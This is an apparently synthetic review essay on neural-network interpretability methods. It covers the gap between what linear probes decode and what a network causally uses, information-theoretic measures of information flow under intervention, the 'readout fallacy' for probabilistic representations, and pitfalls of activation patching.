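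Karim and colleagues define available information as I(V;T) and used information as I(V;Y), where V is the correct word, T is the activation and Y is the model's choice among the candidates. They call the ratio I(V;Y)/I(V;T) routing efficiency. But the prompt determines V, so in an injective model I(V;T) is always the full entropy of V, and the exact ratio depends only on the model's answers. Replacing I(V;T) with the information a probe can extract avoids this problem, but the result then depends on the probe.

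I(V;Y) also doesn't measure whether the answers are correct. If a model always chose the word after V in an alphabetical list of candidates, or the first word when V was last, it would never be right, but its answers would carry all the information about V.

A model calculates its output scores by multiplying the final activation by a matrix. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) explains that a linear probe can do better than the model's output because the two can read the activation along different directions. In Pythia-6.9B, a probe could tell whether a sentence's subject was singular or plural earlier in training than the model's output expressed it. The paper also applied output weights from training step 1,000 to Pythia-1B's activations from step 256. This lowered the loss in predicting the next token by 1.50 nats, so the earlier activations held information that the model's output weights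 couldn't yet use.

Other transformers show similar gaps between what probes can decode and what affects behaviour. Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, trained small models on strings of nested brackets. A model has to match each closing bracket to the most recent opening bracket that is still unmatched. In harder versions of the task, a probe's predictions of nesting depth correlated with the true depth at 0.67, but removing the depth directions did not reduce accuracy. Blocking attention to the matching bracket lowered accuracy on distant pairs by 96.7 percentage points, whereas blocking attention to a random position lowered it by 1.4 points.

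However, further interventions by Sharma and colleagues suggested that the depth and distance directions help determine where the model attends. The model may therefore use this information before the stage where the researchers removed it.

A network can also use activations from which a probe recovers little, so a failed probe doesn't show that an activation is irrelevant to the task. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examined vision transformers that count objects. In the middle layers, replacing the activations at the objects' positions could change the answer, although probes recovered little about the count from them. In the final layer, a probe could read the count from the activations at those positions, but replacing them no longer affected the answer.

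### Components with a common cause

Mutual information between two parts of a network doesn't show that one sends information to the other, because both may depend on the same input. Suppose a network counts ducks and shadows in photographs with two unconnected sets of neurons. Ducks cast many of the shadows, so the two counts often rise and fall together. One neuron is on when there are many ducks, and another is on when there are many shadows. If each is on for half the photographs and they agree on 90 per cent of them, their mutual information is 0.53 bits, even though changing the duck neuron would have no effect on the shadow neuron.

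Conditioning on the input X removes this shared information, but it also removes information that one component actually passes to another. Suppose component B divides the input by three, and component C adds B's result to the input. If the input is 12, B produces 4 and C produces 16. C depends on B, but the input already determines B's output, so observing C adds no information about it. I(B;C|X) is therefore always zero in a deterministic network.

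An informal proposal from 2022, intended as a step towards measuring how modular a network is, uses intervention instead. One first records the usual distribution of B's activations, P(b). One then runs the inputs through the network again, but sets B to values drawn from P(b) independently of the input, and records how C responds. The proposed measure is

Σ P(b) P(c|do(b)) log (P(c|do(b)) / P(c)),

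where the sum runs over values of B and C, and do(b) means that someone has set B to b. In the duck example, setting B doesn't affect C, so P(c|do(b)) equals P(c) and the measure is zero.

Ay and Polani had defined a similar quantity, called information flow, in 2008. As *Quantifying intrinsic causal contributions via structure preserving interventions* (2020) explains, its denominator is the distribution of C under intervention,

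P_do(c) = Σ P(b) P(c|do(b)),

with the sum over values of B. This makes information flow the ordinary mutual information between B and C in the altered network. The 2022 measure equals information flow plus D(P_do‖P), which records how much the intervention changes the overall distribution of C.

Suppose the input in the division example is Gaussian with standard deviation 1. Normally C is exactly four times B, so their mutual information is infinite. When an intervention makes B independent of the input, the input acts as noise, and information flow is ½ log₂ (1 + 1/9), or 0.08 bits. The 2022 measure gives 0.14 bits, because the intervention also narrows the distribution of C.

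### What the intervention assumes

The measures can disagree completely. Suppose A is a fair coin flip, B copies A, and C is 1 when A and B differ. Normally they never differ, so C is always 0. If we set B with a separate coin flip, C is 1 half the time.

| Measure of the dependence of C on B | Value |
|---|---|
| Ordinary mutual information | 0 bits |
| Information flow | 0 bits |
| The 2022 measure | Infinite |
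| Mutual information under intervention, with A held fixed | 1 bit |

Information flow is zero because C is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whichever value we give B. The 2022 measure is infinite because the intervention produces a value of C that normally has probability zero. But if we hold A fixed, B determines C. Ay and Polani also define a version of information flow that holds background variables fixed, but it would give zero here because it draws B from its distribution given A, which allows only one value.

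The result also depends on the distribution we draw B from. Suppose C is on only when B exceeds 3. If B is Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the information flow is 0.015 bits. If we draw B uniformly from −6 to 6, it is 0.81 bits. The first value is closer to what B contributes in normal use, and the second to what C can detect. *Fundamental Properties of Causal Entropy and Information Gain* (2024) makes this distribution an explicit part of its definitions, under the name "intervention protocol".

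The choice of distribution was also the least certain part of the 2022 proposal. The measure was supported only by intuition and a simple coin-toss example, with no proof that it was right and no tests in more complicated cases. The proposal left open how to apply it to components that span several layers and exchange information in both directions, and whether individual neurons were the right units. For continuous activations, it suggested sorting the values into about ten bins, which again makes the result depend on resolution.

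*Confounding Ghost Channels and Causality* (2020) instead proposes a measure of causal information flow that doesn't require perturbing the system, but leaves extending it to more general causal networks for future work.

### Sufficient information and probabilistic representations

A probe can also decode a quantity that the network has not computed. *When sufficiency is insufficient* (Kalburge and Lengyel, 2025) considers claims that a network represents a posterior, the probability distribution of a hidden quantity given what the network has observed. The raw inputs determine the posterior, so a powerful probe can calculate it from a layer that merely copies them. Kalburge and Lengyel use the term "readout fallacy" for concluding from such a probe that the network represents probabilities.

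The functional information bottleneck requires a layer to be both sufficient and minimal. A layer is sufficient if a probe can decode the posterior from it, and minimal if another powerful probe cannot reconstruct the inputs from it.

In Kalburge and Lengyel's first task, two groups of 50 simulated neurons responded noisily to the same stimulus, with a strength that varied from trial to trial. A network with 200 hidden neurons learned to estimate the stimulus from the responses. They compared this network with a "copycat" network that passed on its inputs unchanged and with a benchmark that encoded only the posterior.

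Probes could decode the posterior reasonably well from the trained network, but they could also reconstruct the inputs from it about as well as from the copycat. The result was similar when the groups responded to different stimuli and the network had to estimate the sum of those stimuli. In a third task, a recurrent network with 13 hidden neurons tracked a changing quantity over 40 noisy measurements. It discarded some information about its inputs, but much less than the optimal method does, and the posterior was harder to decode from it than from either comparison network.

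Kalburge and Lengyel conclude that the networks reformatted their inputs instead of computing posteriors. Minimality rules out the copycat, but it isn't evidence of use, because later layers could still not use a layer that encodes only the posterior. A network could also use the posterior without minimality, since a layer could encode both the posterior and the inputs. Kalburge and Lengyel allow for this with a weaker criterion, that a linear probe can isolate the posterior. They found no consistent evidence of this either. In the task with the sum, the gap between linear and nonlinear probes did not differ significantly from the gap in untrained networks.

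### From an effect to a mechanism

In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) propose standards for turning results like these into claims about how a network works. They argue from earlier studies in neuroscience and AI and report no new experiments. They say researchers should first ask how much a result depends on how it was measured, and treat their choice of neurons, directions or circuits as a hypothesis. To show that a network uses some information, researchers should change that information and check whether later activations or behaviour change as expected.

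Such a change shows that a component matters, but not what it does. For example, Hu and colleagues note that briefly silencing one brain region in zebra finches disrupts their singing at once, but birds with permanent damage to that region recover. The immediate effect came partly from disturbing other circuits. Researchers should therefore specify the operation they think a component performs and predict which later quantities will change and which will not. They should then work out how the components depend on one another and test which parts of the explanation hold across training runs, tasks and model sizes.

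When researchers disable an attention head in a language model, later components sometimes make up for part of the loss, so a small effect doesn't prove that the head normally does little.

Interventions can also create activations that the network never normally produces. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) finds that this is common across a wide range of methods, and notes that some experiments multiply a feature's value by up to 15. Such activations can be harmless, but they can also change how the later layers behave.

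Researchers often use patching, which replaces part of an activation with its value from another input. According to the review of earlier work in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026), Makelov and colleagues showed that patching can produce the expected behaviour through a pathway that is normally dormant, though Wu and colleagues disputed how common this is. To test methods for detecting the problem, *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* takes real models and adds pathways that have no effect on the benchmark prompts. Because the researchers know where these pathways are, they can check which interventions give misleading results.

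Resampling values from other inputs, or moving altered activations back towards the natural distribution, can make interventions more realistic. But an intervention can still be unrealistic when each component takes only its usual values. In the coin example, B is always 0 or 1, as usual, but half of its combinations with A never occur in the unaltered network. The 2022 measure can't avoid such combinations, because it breaks the link between B and the input.
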